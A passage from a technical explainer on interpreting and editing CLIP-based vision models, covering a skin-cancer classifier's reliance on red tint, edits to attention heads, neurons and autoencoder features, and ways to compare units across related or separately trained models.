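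They also examined a skin cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP and found that it treated a red tint as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Changing the red colouring in the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, which confirmed that the classifier relied on it. Retraining the classifier with random changes along the red direction reduced the drop in accuracy from 20.6 to 5.1 points. When no autoencoder is available, neurons are a reasonable place to start, because describing them requires no training and the mix of concepts each one responds to suggests combinations of objects to test.

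The best evidence so far supports editing attention heads and their singular vectors. They write directly to the class token, and both the Waterbirds and the typographic results show large gains with little loss elsewhere. An edit to one neuron is more likely to miss its target because of redundancy and self-repair. If an autoencoder feature is the only unit that isolates the concept, it is safer to subtract that feature's contribution from the original vector than to replace the whole vector with the autoencoder's version, which would add reconstruction error to every image.

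The right unit for comparing models depends on how closely the models are related. *From Weights to Concepts* compared a CLIP model before and after further training on flowers, pets or birds. The singular vectors hardly changed, so one can match them across the two versions. The main directions of the change in weights also fitted the new task, with descriptions such as "alpine flowers" for the flower data. One can also match neurons by their position if both versions started from the same weights.

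When two models are trained separately, neuron 4 in one has nothing to do with neuron 4 in the other. Training an autoencoder on each model doesn't solve this, because two autoencoders can learn different features even from the same model. Ro and colleagues mention a method that trains autoencoders jointly on several vision models, which gives them a common set of features. One can also compare two CLIP models without matching individual neurons, by describing the neurons of each from the same text pool and comparing which concepts appear.
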